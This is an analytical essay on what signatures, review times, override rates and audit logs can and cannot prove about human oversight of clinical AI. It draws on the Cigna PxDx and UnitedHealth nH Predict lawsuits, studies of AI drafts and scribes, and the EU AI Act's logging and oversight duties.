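Generative AI makes the physician's part of this work harder. Speech recognition in 2016 often produced obvious nonsense, such as "neck veins are evaluated" for "follow up in 3 to 5 days". Modern AI scribes write fluent sentences, and O'Kane and colleagues report that their most common mistake is omission. In the studies they reviewed, scribes omitted clinically relevant content from about 3.5 percent of transcript sentences and invented content in about 1.5 percent of note sentences. To catch an omission, the physician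 has to remember what the patient said and notice that it is missing. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

Few signed notes get a second check for errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, by Zhou and colleagues, reports a pilot from the summer of 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and filled in a survey about errors for 356 of them. For the other 7,189, an auditor would have to rely on the signatures and the supplier's figure for how much of the text physicians had changed.

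## What review times and override rates reveal

Auditors can learn little from a signature, but they can also check how long reviews took and how often reviewers overrode the AI. Software usually stores enough data to calculate both figures for thousands of decisions at once. These figures are much more useful for detecting missing reviews than for confirming that a real review took place.

### Why a short review proves more than a long one

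An adult reads roughly four words a second, so a reviewer who approves a case within two seconds of opening it could have read about eight words. If the log is accurate, they did not read the patient's chart in that time. A two-minute entry doesn't show whether the reviewer read the chart, because they may have studied it or taken a phone call with the case on the screen. The likelihood ratio can be near 0 for a two-second entry but may be only slightly above 1 for a two-minute entry.

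Even a very short review does not always rule out oversight, since the physician may have read the chart earlier or the draft may be too simple to require reading it. An auditor therefore has to find out what the check required and whether the reviewer could have done it at another time. The dizzy patient's physician spent 81 seconds on her message, long enough to open the emergency department's note and read a few lines, so the total time doesn't show whether the physician did so.

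An average review time also limits how many reviews can have been long. If reviews take 1.2 seconds on average, 50 of them take one minute in total, so at most one review in 50 can have lasted a full minute.

### Cigna's PxDx system

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had listed tests and treatments, along with the diagnoses for which it would pay for them. Software compared claims with the list and sent mismatches to medical directors, the doctors Cigna employs to review claims. According to former employees, the medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds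 to do 50 at a time," one said.

ProPublica relied on internal documents and former employees, some of them anonymous, but other numbers it reported allow a rough check of the 1.2-second figure. A company scorecard listed 121,000 PxDx cases for one medical director in January and February 2022, which former Cigna doctors said were denials. If the doctor had spent eight hours on these claims on each of the 41 weekdays in those months, each claim would still have received less than ten seconds. Even if the 1.2-second figure were several times too low, the conclusion about reading charts would be the same.

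Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it was "incorrect" that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details and did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. It also said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody is refused care because the reviews take place after treatment. Both points may be true, but neither explains how a doctor could examine a claim in about a second.

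Cigna issued these denials on medical grounds, so the patient's chart could matter. That weakens a better defence of the doctor, which is that a mismatch settled the claim and left nothing to examine. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the list, told ProPublica that it identified claims the company had a right to deny. But when Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, Cigna refused to pay because the test was "not medically necessary", and another of its doctors upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

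The review times are evidence that the doctors were not checking the list's results against patients' records, so their signatures gave no protection against a denial that was wrong for a reason found only in the chart. Neither the review times nor the one reversal can show how often the list was wrong, and most of the 300,000 denials might have been correct under patients' plans.

PxDx is probably not AI in the usual current sense, because the published descriptions mention no software that learns from data. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm", and Cigna (2025) repeated in a court filing that it is not an "algorithm". The denial that it is an algorithm is hard to accept, since an algorithm is a fixed series of steps and PxDx follows such a series when it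 compares claims with a list. Whether PxDx is AI may matter under laws that apply specifically to insurers' AI, but it matters less to an auditor, because a doctor who accepts a computer's results in batches leaves the same log whatever kind of software produced them.

### The lawsuits over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language, and that at 1.2 seconds per request, doctors allegedly could not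 even oversee the algorithm.

The 1.2-second figure is an allegation. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at this stage, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore addresses what would follow if the doctors took 1.2 seconds and does not establish that they did.

In the same order, the judge dismissed three plaintiffs' claims about PxDx because a record was missing. A Cigna medical officer had stated under oath that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that no such letter existed for these three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely concealed its use of PxDx but offered no evidence. A missing letter is strong evidence only if the software reliably produces one, and the assurance that it does came from Cigna, the defendant. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based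 Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, some insurers in other cases have denied that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims at all, and proving otherwise can be difficult.

No trial has yet tested the 1.2-second figure, and the case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in late August 2026. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), lawyers for both sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and that they had more witnesses to question. They proposed an October 29 deadline for the two remaining plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. A parallel class action over PxDx in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, shares documents and witnesses with this case.

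### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The influence of UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool is harder to see in a log. The tool estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, for example after a fracture, by comparing them with earlier patients. People insured under UnitedHealth's private Medicare plans sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used these estimates in place of physicians' judgement to end coverage. Their surviving claims are for breach of contract, because the plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

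UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process with much more human involvement than PxDx. Care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, use nH Predict to help choose when to review a patient's stay. They can approve more care but cannot deny it. They refer cases they are unsure about to one of about 122 medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict.

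This account comes from the defendant and its staff. Even if it is accurate, the tool could still affect the result, because a patient whose case is reviewed on day 14 can lose coverage that day, while a patient with a later review date cannot. A log of how long the medical director spent on the case would not show this influence.

The patients' lawyers have won access to records that might show how much human oversight there was. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over policies and training materials going back to 2017, and documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth also had to produce evaluation and pay records for staff who make recommendations about post-acute care, and the records of an internal AI Review Board that oversaw the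 tool, which it had argued were irrelevant. It did not have to disclose the source code or underlying data, and the judge did not yet decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool it operates, nH Predict, in 2019. This is consistent with the patients' allegation, but naviHealth also brought its own reviewers and procedures, so the increase alone cannot show how much the software contributed or whether any physician deferred to it.

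This case was also far from a verdict in the autumn of 2026. On September 1, the judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

The 90 percent error rate often cited for nH Predict is based on appeals of denials, not on a check of the tool's predictions. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traces it to the complaint against UnitedHealth, which alleges that about 90 percent of denials were overturned on appeal and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The patients who appeal are probably those with the strongest cases, so the reversal rate can't be applied to the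 other 99,800 denials. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18 percent to almost 100 percent.

### What an override rate leaves out

An override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change. Hospitals can calculate it easily, and it seems to measure vigilance. But it combines the quality of the system with the quality of the reviewer. If reviewers override only wrong outputs, the relationship is:

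override rate = system's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors from a system that is wrong 1.25 percent of the time has an override rate of 1 percent. So does a reviewer who catches 20 percent of errors from a system that is wrong 5 percent of the time. In practice, reviewers also override some correct outputs, so one who overrides outputs at random could also reach 1 percent. The table gives invented results for 10,000 outputs.

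| Reviewer | System's error rate | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Errors that get through | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors | 1.25% | 125 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 1% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 5% | 500 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 1% |
| Overrides 1% at random | 5% | 500 | 5 | 95 | 495 | 1% |

The number of missed errors ranges from 25 to 495, but a dashboard would show the same 1 percent override rate each time. The rate can also stay level while safety gets worse. If a software update raised the error rate from 1.25 to 5 percent, and reviewers who had grown used to good outputs now caught 20 percent of errors instead of 80, the override rate would stay at 1 percent.

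An override rate of zero could mean that the system made no errors or that reviewers never checked its outputs. The override rate becomes useful once someone has independently measured the system's error rate, mainly because it can then show that reviewers missed errors. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong and reviewers override 1 percent of all outputs, they catch at most a fifth of the errors, even if every override is justified. An override rate of 5 percent would not prove that they caught every error, because some of the outputs they overrode might have been correct.

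### Audit-log studies of AI drafts

Researchers have used audit logs to study how clinicians handle AI-drafted replies to patients. In the New York study, 75 professionals used 19.4 percent of drafts. The remaining 80.6 percent can't all be counted as rejections by attentive reviewers, because some drafts went unused when nobody wrote back to the patient. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* also found that the software wrote drafts for every message, including the 80 percent that received no response.

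The drafts' style also mattered. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. Use rose from 12 to 20 percent after the health system refined its prompts. The drafts had become more to reviewers' liking, but an auditor who saw only the falling override rate might have concluded that reviewers were becoming less careful.

A physician who selects an AI draft has not necessarily accepted it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examined 919 replies by 100 physicians at a Dutch hospital. The physicians chose "start with draft" for 529 of them, or 58 percent, but in 302 of those the final message matched less than 10 percent of the draft. Some physicians may have selected the draft by accident and then deleted it. The other 227, about a quarter of all 919 replies, kept more of the AI's text.

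The choice also varied greatly between departments, although all used the same prompts. Neurologists started with the draft for 95 percent of replies and oncologists for 21 percent. Oncologists may be more sceptical, or they may receive messages that the software answers badly, but the log doesn't show which explanation is right.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that their findings on use and editing imply safe use, but their data are not enough to show this. They measured how often physicians used drafts, how much they edited them and how long they took, but not how many drafts contained errors or how many of those errors physicians caught.

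Their time measurements show that a log only loosely reflects attention. Like Garcia and colleagues at Stanford, they measured how long physicians took to start a reply and how long they then took to send it. These are median times for replies that kept at least 10 percent of the draft, grouped by length.

| Length of reply | Words in the draft | Seconds before starting the reply | Seconds from start to sending |
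|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 34 | 56 | 43 |
| Medium | 53 | 53 | 74 |
| Long | 100 | 55 | 145 |

The first interval hardly changed with the length of the draft, which suggests that it didn't mainly measure how long physicians spent reading the draft. They may have spent most of it on the patient's message or chart, and read the draft closely only while editing. An auditor who treated this interval as the "review time" would therefore not be measuring how long physicians spent reviewing the draft.

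A review time can look suspicious or normal depending on the replies it is compared with. The dizzy patient's physician took 81 seconds in all. The middle half of the Dutch replies in this group took between 85 and 254 seconds, so her physician was faster than at least three-quarters of them. But the middle half of short replies took between 64 and 184 seconds, so 81 seconds is unremarkable among those.

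Long intervals are even harder to interpret because a careful review and a break can leave the same gap in a log. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues excluded messages if the physician took more than ten minutes to start the reply or more than six minutes to write it, because such gaps probably reflected interruptions or other work. Each limit removed about 4 percent of messages. The limits are sensible for estimating typical writing times, but they would also have excluded a message if the physician spent 12 minutes reading an old chart or phoning the patient.

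### When the measure becomes a target

Reviewers who know they are being measured can change their numbers without changing how they review cases. Cigna gave its medical directors a monthly scorecard with the number of PxDx cases each had cleared, according to ProPublica. A later ProPublica report, reposted by the physicians' group PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed a "handle time" for other kinds of review: four minutes for a request for advance approval and four and a half minutes for a decision about hospital discharge. Some medical directors complained that they could not do a good job in four minutes.

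Under a target like this, a four-minute entry is weak evidence of how long the case needed. The doctor may have understood a simple request in one minute, or abandoned a complicated one because the time was up. A regulator could set a minimum time instead, but reviewers could meet it by leaving the case open while they did something else. Two-second entries would then disappear from the log even if no one read more charts, and auditors would lose the most useful evidence that review times provide.

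Targets can distort override rates in either direction. Potter, citing the news site STAT, writes that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the days nH Predict projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, that would be a margin of less than five hours, though the target may have applied to averages rather than to each patient. If staff faced that pressure, close agreement with the tool would be poor evidence that its projections were right, because staff had a reason to agree with it whether or not they were.

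A hospital worried about automation bias might expect reviewers to override at least 1 percent of outputs. A reviewer who rejected one output in every hundred at random would meet that target while letting almost every error through. If the hospital counted edits to drafts as overrides, trivial changes such as replacing "Hi" with "Hello" would also count toward the target.

An auditor can detect an impossible workload by comparing the total number of decisions with the hours staff worked, even if every individual entry looks plausible. This check is harder to game than individual review times, which a reviewer can inflate by leaving a window open. One Cigna doctor handled 121,000 claims in 41 weekdays, which contained 328 working hours. At one minute each, those reviews would have taken more than 2,000 hours. The comparison works only if reviewers do not run several cases at once, so the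 auditor also needs to look for reviews with overlapping times.

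## The argument that the records are still necessary

Defenders of process records can accept that a signature proves little. They argue that an outsider would know even less without records, and that some facts about a review cannot be recovered later. They also argue that records show who has to answer for a decision and reveal faults that one reviewer could not notice, and that the absence of an expected entry serves as a warning.

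### Facts that disappear after a decision

Suppose the dizzy patient falls again, and six months later her lawyer asks what her physician had on the screen. By then the hospital may have replaced the model and changed its instructions. Even the same model might not produce the same draft again. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) studied a language model that answered questions about patients' charts at a San Diego health system. When the software repeated a question about the same patient, the answers all agreed for only 83.6 percent of patient-question pairs.

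Users of Futurium, an online forum run by the European Commission, discussed this problem in June 2026 under Phiri's post *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*. Their posts do not represent the Commission's view. Phiri imagined a clinician overriding an AI recommendation and asked whether the organisation could later show what the clinician saw, which model version and confidence score were involved, and whether it was still possible to intervene. Royce Priem replied that the first and last of these exist only at that moment: "either something captured them when the decision was made, or they're gone".

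Another user, Mototsugu Shiraki, proposed a record with four parts: the question the clinician had to decide, their aim, the limits on what they could do (including whether the action was still reversible), and their reasons. Shiraki wanted clinicians to state their aim when they made the decision because they could otherwise adjust it later to fit the outcome. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that such records make investigations more accurate. Phiri also had a stake in the idea, and ended the discussion by promoting a trademarked framework, the Decision Context Record.

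Priem's claim is too strong for some of these facts. The hospital could look up the model version in its upgrade notes and rebuild the chart from its history of changes. It also would not need a log to show that the reply was reversible until the physician sent it. But if the hospital did not save the draft, the draft is probably lost. Noori and colleagues point out that the ordinary audit logs of record systems do not capture the use of AI models. They propose a protocol called MedLog, which creates a record each time a model runs. The record includes the model's version, inputs and outputs, the user and, where possible, the user's feedback and the patient's outcome.

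Even a perfect copy of the screen would not show what the physician noticed. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that records the evidence available at each stage of a case and the probability it gave to each option, so that doctors can go through a missed diagnosis step by step. Such a record could explain the software's part in an error, but not the clinician's. The researchers evaluated the agent only on past cases and left the question of how clinicians would use the record to later studies.

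### Someone to answer for the decision

Investigators cannot question a reviewer they cannot identify. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on hospital AI, gives an example in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this kind of gap an "accountability vacuum", a term that covers duties nobody has clearly assigned or nobody consistently carries out.

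Names are especially useful for decisions made far from the patient. If the dizzy patient's hospital had told its software to leave out advice about urgent care, as Emory did, her physician might not know who wrote that instruction. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* proposes that hospitals document the whole chain of responsibility before deploying a tool. The document would name who is responsible for local validation, routine monitoring, user training and incident review, and who can suspend the tool. An investigator would then know whom to question besides the physician.

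The weakness of this argument is that a hospital can fill in every name and still have nobody overseeing the AI. The names may also be misleading, because an approval log records the clinician who clicked, however little influence they had on the decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found 13 papers in which responsibility stayed with the clinician, and two that warned that influence over decisions was spreading to vendors, developers and the people who design workflows.

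### Faults that only pooled records reveal

According to Noori and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration has emphasised that clinicians cannot feasibly oversee every output of generative AI. Even if they could, they would miss some faults because each output looks reasonable by itself.

Noori and colleagues found such a fault in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, where an AI system called BEACON warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. They analysed 223,840 MedLog records from 212 admissions. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average predicted risk dropped from 0.18 to 0.01 as the latest laboratory result aged from under 2 hours to over 22. The model partly used a recent test as a sign that clinicians were worried, so its score fell when nobody had ordered one. A clinician at the bedside would have seen only a reassuringly low number.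 The effect had seemed minor in earlier tests of the model, but those tests excluded periods when measurements were missing.

Pooled records can also reveal a fault that affects very few cases. A model at Mount Sinai in New York predicted whether patients would miss their appointments. Evening appointments accounted for 0.07 percent of its 2.9 million predictions. The model predicted that 31.7 percent of patients with these appointments would miss them, but 58.5 percent did.

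Such records can also help assess a reviewer. In a pilot at a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, a study clinician responded to AI alerts about patients with tetanus. For one patient, the log contained five alerts that the clinician had dismissed or marked as uncertain in the six hours before the illness reached its most severe grade. One patient is too few to judge anyone by, and dismissing an alert may have been reasonable given the information available. But a hospital that collected hundreds of such cases could see whether a reviewer regularly dismissed alerts that turned out to be right.

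This is the defenders' most persuasive argument, but it supports a different kind of record from the ones hospitals usually offer as proof. The Bern team needed the model's inputs and scores and the patients' later condition, and signatures would not have helped. The word "only" also exaggerates, since staff sometimes notice a pattern before anyone checks the records. Clinicians in Bern had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the records then confirmed that 16.5 percent of all alarms came in the first hour. The team stopped sending physicians the alerts generated during that hour.

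### What a missing record means

Clinicians often hear the rule "not documented, not done". If staff recorded everything they did, a missing entry would mean that nobody had done the task. Even then, an entry would not prove that the task had been done, because staff can record things they did not do. The nurses in Copenhagen, for example, ticked off introductions that the video did not show.

Criminal cases against nurses at the Princess of Wales Hospital in Bridgend, Wales, show that a missing entry can be a good warning even when it is poor proof. The nurses tested patients' blood sugar with handheld meters and wrote the results on paper charts. When a nurse docked a meter, it uploaded its readings to a database. The Independent reports that the faked results were discovered because patients' charts differed from the readings on one nurse's meter. Three nurses pleaded guilty to wilful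 neglect, and two went to prison.

Two other nurses pleaded not guilty. The case against them also relied on readings that appeared on paper but not on the meters or in the database. During their trial, two experts examined a folder where the system put readings it could not process. None of the 18,546 rejected tests in the folder matched the missing ones, but the experts concluded that it had lost significant amounts of data. An engineer from the manufacturer had also worked on the database, without keeping notes, before the police obtained their copy. In an October 2015 ruling, published as *R v Cahill; R v Pugh* (Crowther, 2017), the judge excluded the database evidence because it could lead the jury to conclude, wrongly, that the missing results had never reached the system. The prosecution then offered no evidence, and the case ended.

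In the invented department, 10 percent of careful reviewers and 80 percent of careless ones leave no entry for opening a chart, so a missing entry lowers a 50 percent belief that the reviewer was careful to about 11 percent. If the software lost half of all entries at random, 55 percent of careful reviewers and 90 percent of careless ones would have no entry, and a missing entry would lower the belief only to about 38 percent. A surviving entry would be as informative as before, because the loss would affect both groups equally. An investigator who finds a gap therefore has to find out how often the system loses data before blaming anyone.

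A gap in the records is also useful as a warning only if someone looks for it. The Bridgend database had a field to show whether someone had reviewed each reading. Thimbleby (2018), a computer scientist who was an expert witness for the defence, reports in *Misunderstanding IT* that this field was marked "No" for all but two entries. He adds that basic errors had built up in the database for years without anyone at the hospital correcting them.

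### Whether logs can verify human control

Some medical authors go further than calling records useful. In *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, Bignami, Berdini and Bellini (2026) discuss the European Union's AI Act, which requires logging for high-risk systems, and write that documentation and logging "ensure ex post verification of algorithmic performance and human control". If that is right, an auditor could later establish from the records that people had been in control.

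Bignami and colleagues cite no study showing that logs can verify human control. Their narrower claim, that logging lets people verify the algorithm's outputs, is much easier to defend. The Bern team verified outputs by comparing risk scores with patients' later condition. Verifying human control is harder because it depends on what the reviewer noticed. Logs can still provide evidence that control was lacking, as the review times reported for Cigna's PxDx do.

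To determine whether a reviewer missed an error, an auditor also has to establish that there was one, and people may disagree about this even with a detailed record. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), annotators examined recorded decisions by clinical AI systems together with the evidence available at the time. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.28 for whether a decision contained an error, 0.16 for whether it carried moderate or severe potential harm, and 0.04 for whether it was unacceptable. Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly all the cases fall into one category. Still, these figures give little reason to think that a complete log would settle whether the dizzy patient's draft was wrong.

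Checking afterwards may also come too late to prevent harm. A log might help the dizzy patient with a legal claim, but it would not prevent her second fall. Baydili and colleagues suggest that later audits might be enough for administrative tasks, but that decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger controls beforehand.

### Four claims about necessity

People who call records "necessary" for oversight may mean that oversight cannot happen without them or that nobody can prove it without them. Others make the weaker claim that records help to prove oversight, or the stronger claim that records are enough to prove it. Whether each claim is true depends on what the reviewer is overseeing.

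| Claim | For one AI output | For the running system |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight cannot happen without records | False | Nearly true |
| Nobody can prove oversight without records | Nearly true, unless someone watched | Nearly true |
| Records help to prove oversight | True of informative entries | True |
| Records are enough to prove oversight | False | Sometimes true |

Oversight can happen without records. Suppose a colleague has told the dizzy patient's physician about her fall. The physician phones her from a private mobile, learns that she tripped over a rug before she started the new tablet, decides that the draft is safe and sends it unchanged. This counts as oversight because the physician examined the draft, would probably have noticed a serious error and could have prevented it. But the audit trail might contain the same three rows as if the physician had not thought about the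 draft at all.

Defenders could reply that making the record is sometimes part of the check. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) presents a tool for evaluating documents, designed for use outside healthcare, that requires reviewers to record their own assessment before they see the AI's. But that is a feature of one design, and people can form an independent judgement without writing it down. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, having to commit to a first answer did not make participants more accurate overall.

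The claim is much more plausible for a running system, because nobody can follow thousands of drafts from memory. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance officers who work from audit findings, reports of harm and evidence that staff are using a tool outside its approved purpose. Without these records, the officers would have almost nothing to oversee.

Oversight can happen without the hospital being able to prove it later. Researchers in Copenhagen and Sydney could judge checks without the official records because they had filmed or watched the checks. Nobody was watching the dizzy patient's physician, though six months later the physician could still describe the phone call and the patient could confirm it. Most patients would have no such call to remember, so for an ordinary past decision, the hospital would have little evidence except its records.

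Records come closest to proving human oversight when they document a correction to the whole system. The Bern team's records contain the pattern of early alarms, an analysis of that pattern and the resulting change to the alerts. If the records are authentic, they show that someone monitored the system's performance and could change the system.

### What the records cost

Automatic logging takes almost none of a reviewer's time, but written explanations take longer. If a physician answers 50 messages a day and must spend 20 seconds explaining each decision, the explanations add nearly 17 minutes, enough to answer 12 more messages at 81 seconds each. If the physician makes up the time by opening fewer charts, oversight will get worse even though the records improve.

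US hospitals already have a heavy reporting burden. Noori and colleagues cite an estimate that manual reporting of quality measures takes 785 hours per physician each year, or about 15 hours a week. That figure does not cover AI oversight, but it shows how much time reporting can take. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of 74 official documents about AI scribes, found that the guidance relies on clinicians to verify the notes but often neither defines this work nor provides resources for it. It recommends protected review time, which would probably help patients more than another documentation requirement.

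Remy Wehrung, a participant in the Futurium exchange, expected organisations to use AI agents to capture the decision context automatically. Shiraki answered that software could verify that a step happened but could not supply the clinician's reasons if nobody had recorded them. Hospitals could limit the work by asking clinicians for reasons in only a sample of cases. MedLog similarly allows a hospital to keep detailed records for a random sample, for risky cases or after a major update. A sample can be enough to detect drift, but it is less useful to an individual patient, whose case may not be in it.

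Detailed logs also create privacy risks, because they can contain patients' identities, medical details and traces of clinicians' behavior. Noori and colleagues suggest storing references to clinical data instead of copies. This reduces exposure, but an investigator can then reconstruct a decision only if the hospital has kept the original data as it was at the time.

Staff have reason to worry about how others will use these traces. At Bridgend, nurses sometimes scanned their own badge instead of the patient's barcode to get a quick reading. The database contained about 700 such scans under 200 nurses' identifiers, a quarter of the identifiers it held. Thimbleby thinks the nurses probably did not know this was a problem or that the system was recording it, but the prosecution planned to use the scans as evidence of bad character. Clinicians who expect similar treatment may leave out the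 most informative entries, such as a note that they were unsure about a draft.

Logs can lead people to blame the wrong person even when the entries look precise. *Tom Wainwright secures acquittal for nurse accused of stealing drugs*, published by the defence barrister's own chambers, Garden Court Chambers, describes a case against a nurse at a London children's hospital. Reports from computerised drug cabinets appeared to show her withdrawing drugs for herself. The case collapsed after prosecution witnesses admitted that the computer evidence was unreliable.

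Clinicians can also take the blame for faults that began elsewhere. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, participants did not know whether the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the regulator would answer for harm that AI had influenced. The American Medical Association argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Its proposals also target indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which determine who bears the cost of a claim (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). An approval log that names only the physician makes it harder to share responsibility this way, because it omits the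 vendor's update and the hospital's settings.

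## What laws, courts and accreditors accept as proof

A rule about human oversight can require an organisation to keep a record, to give its reviewers the capacity to intervene, or to achieve a result, such as catching most serious errors. Most rules that apply to healthcare require records or capacity, and very few require anyone to measure results. The burden of proof also matters, because a hospital with little evidence is in more trouble if it must show that oversight operated than if a patient must show that it did not.

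### Logging and oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats logging and human oversight as separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops and sells the system, and the deployer, usually the hospital, which uses it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the articles as amended in July 2026.

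Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to build the system so that it logs events automatically throughout its life, and Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Hospitals have a matching duty under Article 26. In their paper *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) list this duty among the obligations of healthcare facilities.

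Article 12 gives these logs three purposes, which are to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the product after sale, and to help the deployer monitor how the system runs. None of these requires recording whether a clinician examined an output. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the logs must also identify the people who verified a match. The lawmakers therefore knew how to require an entry about the reviewer but did not require one for medical AI. This is a reason to doubt the claim by Bignami and colleagues that logging under the Act ensures that human control can be verified later.

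Article 14 demands a capacity. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
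- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the hospital to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These requirements are close to van de Sande and colleagues' conditions for meaningful oversight, except that neither article of the law mentions time. A regulator could reasonably read "support" to include it.

Neither article requires a measured result. The closest they come is the word "effectively" and the stated aim of preventing or minimising risks. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but no provision requires anyone to state what share of the system's errors its overseers catch.

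The burden of proof falls mainly on the provider. If a national authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must demonstrate that the system meets the requirements, including those on logging and oversight, and hand over the documents and any logs it controls. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from VDE, a German technology association that sells compliance services, adds that the provider's technical documentation must assess the oversight measures. All of this concerns the product's design, so a provider could prove that physicians are able to override its tool without knowing whether physicians at any particular hospital ever look at the output.

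Hospitals must cooperate with the authorities, but Article 26 doesn't require them to demonstrate, on request, that their oversight worked. They still have a strong reason to comply, because, as Dennstädt and colleagues point out, fines for breaching the high-risk obligations can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

The retention periods are also longer for plans than for records of use. A provider must keep for ten years the technical documentation that describes how oversight was supposed to work, but it may be able to delete the automatic logs of use after six months. Malpractice claims often begin more than six months after the event, when those logs may already be gone.

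### How a hospital can meet one duty and fail the other

Consider two invented clinics in the EU that use AI to flag suspicious thyroid nodules, after the high-risk rules have begun to apply.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Every scan, score, software version and time, kept for a year | The same entries, deleted after three months |
| Reviewer | A trained endocrinologist, who may not disregard a flag without the department head's permission | A trained endocrinologist, who may disregard any flag and has time to examine the patient |
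| Logging duty | Met | Failed |
| Oversight duty | Failed | Met |

Clinic A has the better documentation, but its endocrinologist, though competent and trained, lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. An inspector could not tell this from a long run of accepted flags in the log, and would have to read the clinic's internal rules or ask the endocrinologist what happens when they disagree.

*ComplianceAtlas* lists five kinds of logging gap and five kinds of oversight gap, and explains why the two need different inspections. Most logging gaps come from decisions made before anyone uses the system, so fixed rules can find most of them in a questionnaire. To find a retention gap, the framework's software compares the stated retention period with six months, and it got this right every time in a test on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems. Most oversight gaps appear only when someone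 tests or runs the system. But the software relies on what organisations write about themselves, so if Clinic A answered that its reviewers can override the tool, the software would probably treat that answer as true.

### When the duties begin, and for which tools

None of these duties binds a hospital yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, set two starting dates for the high-risk rules:

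- December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients
- August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, which include medical devices

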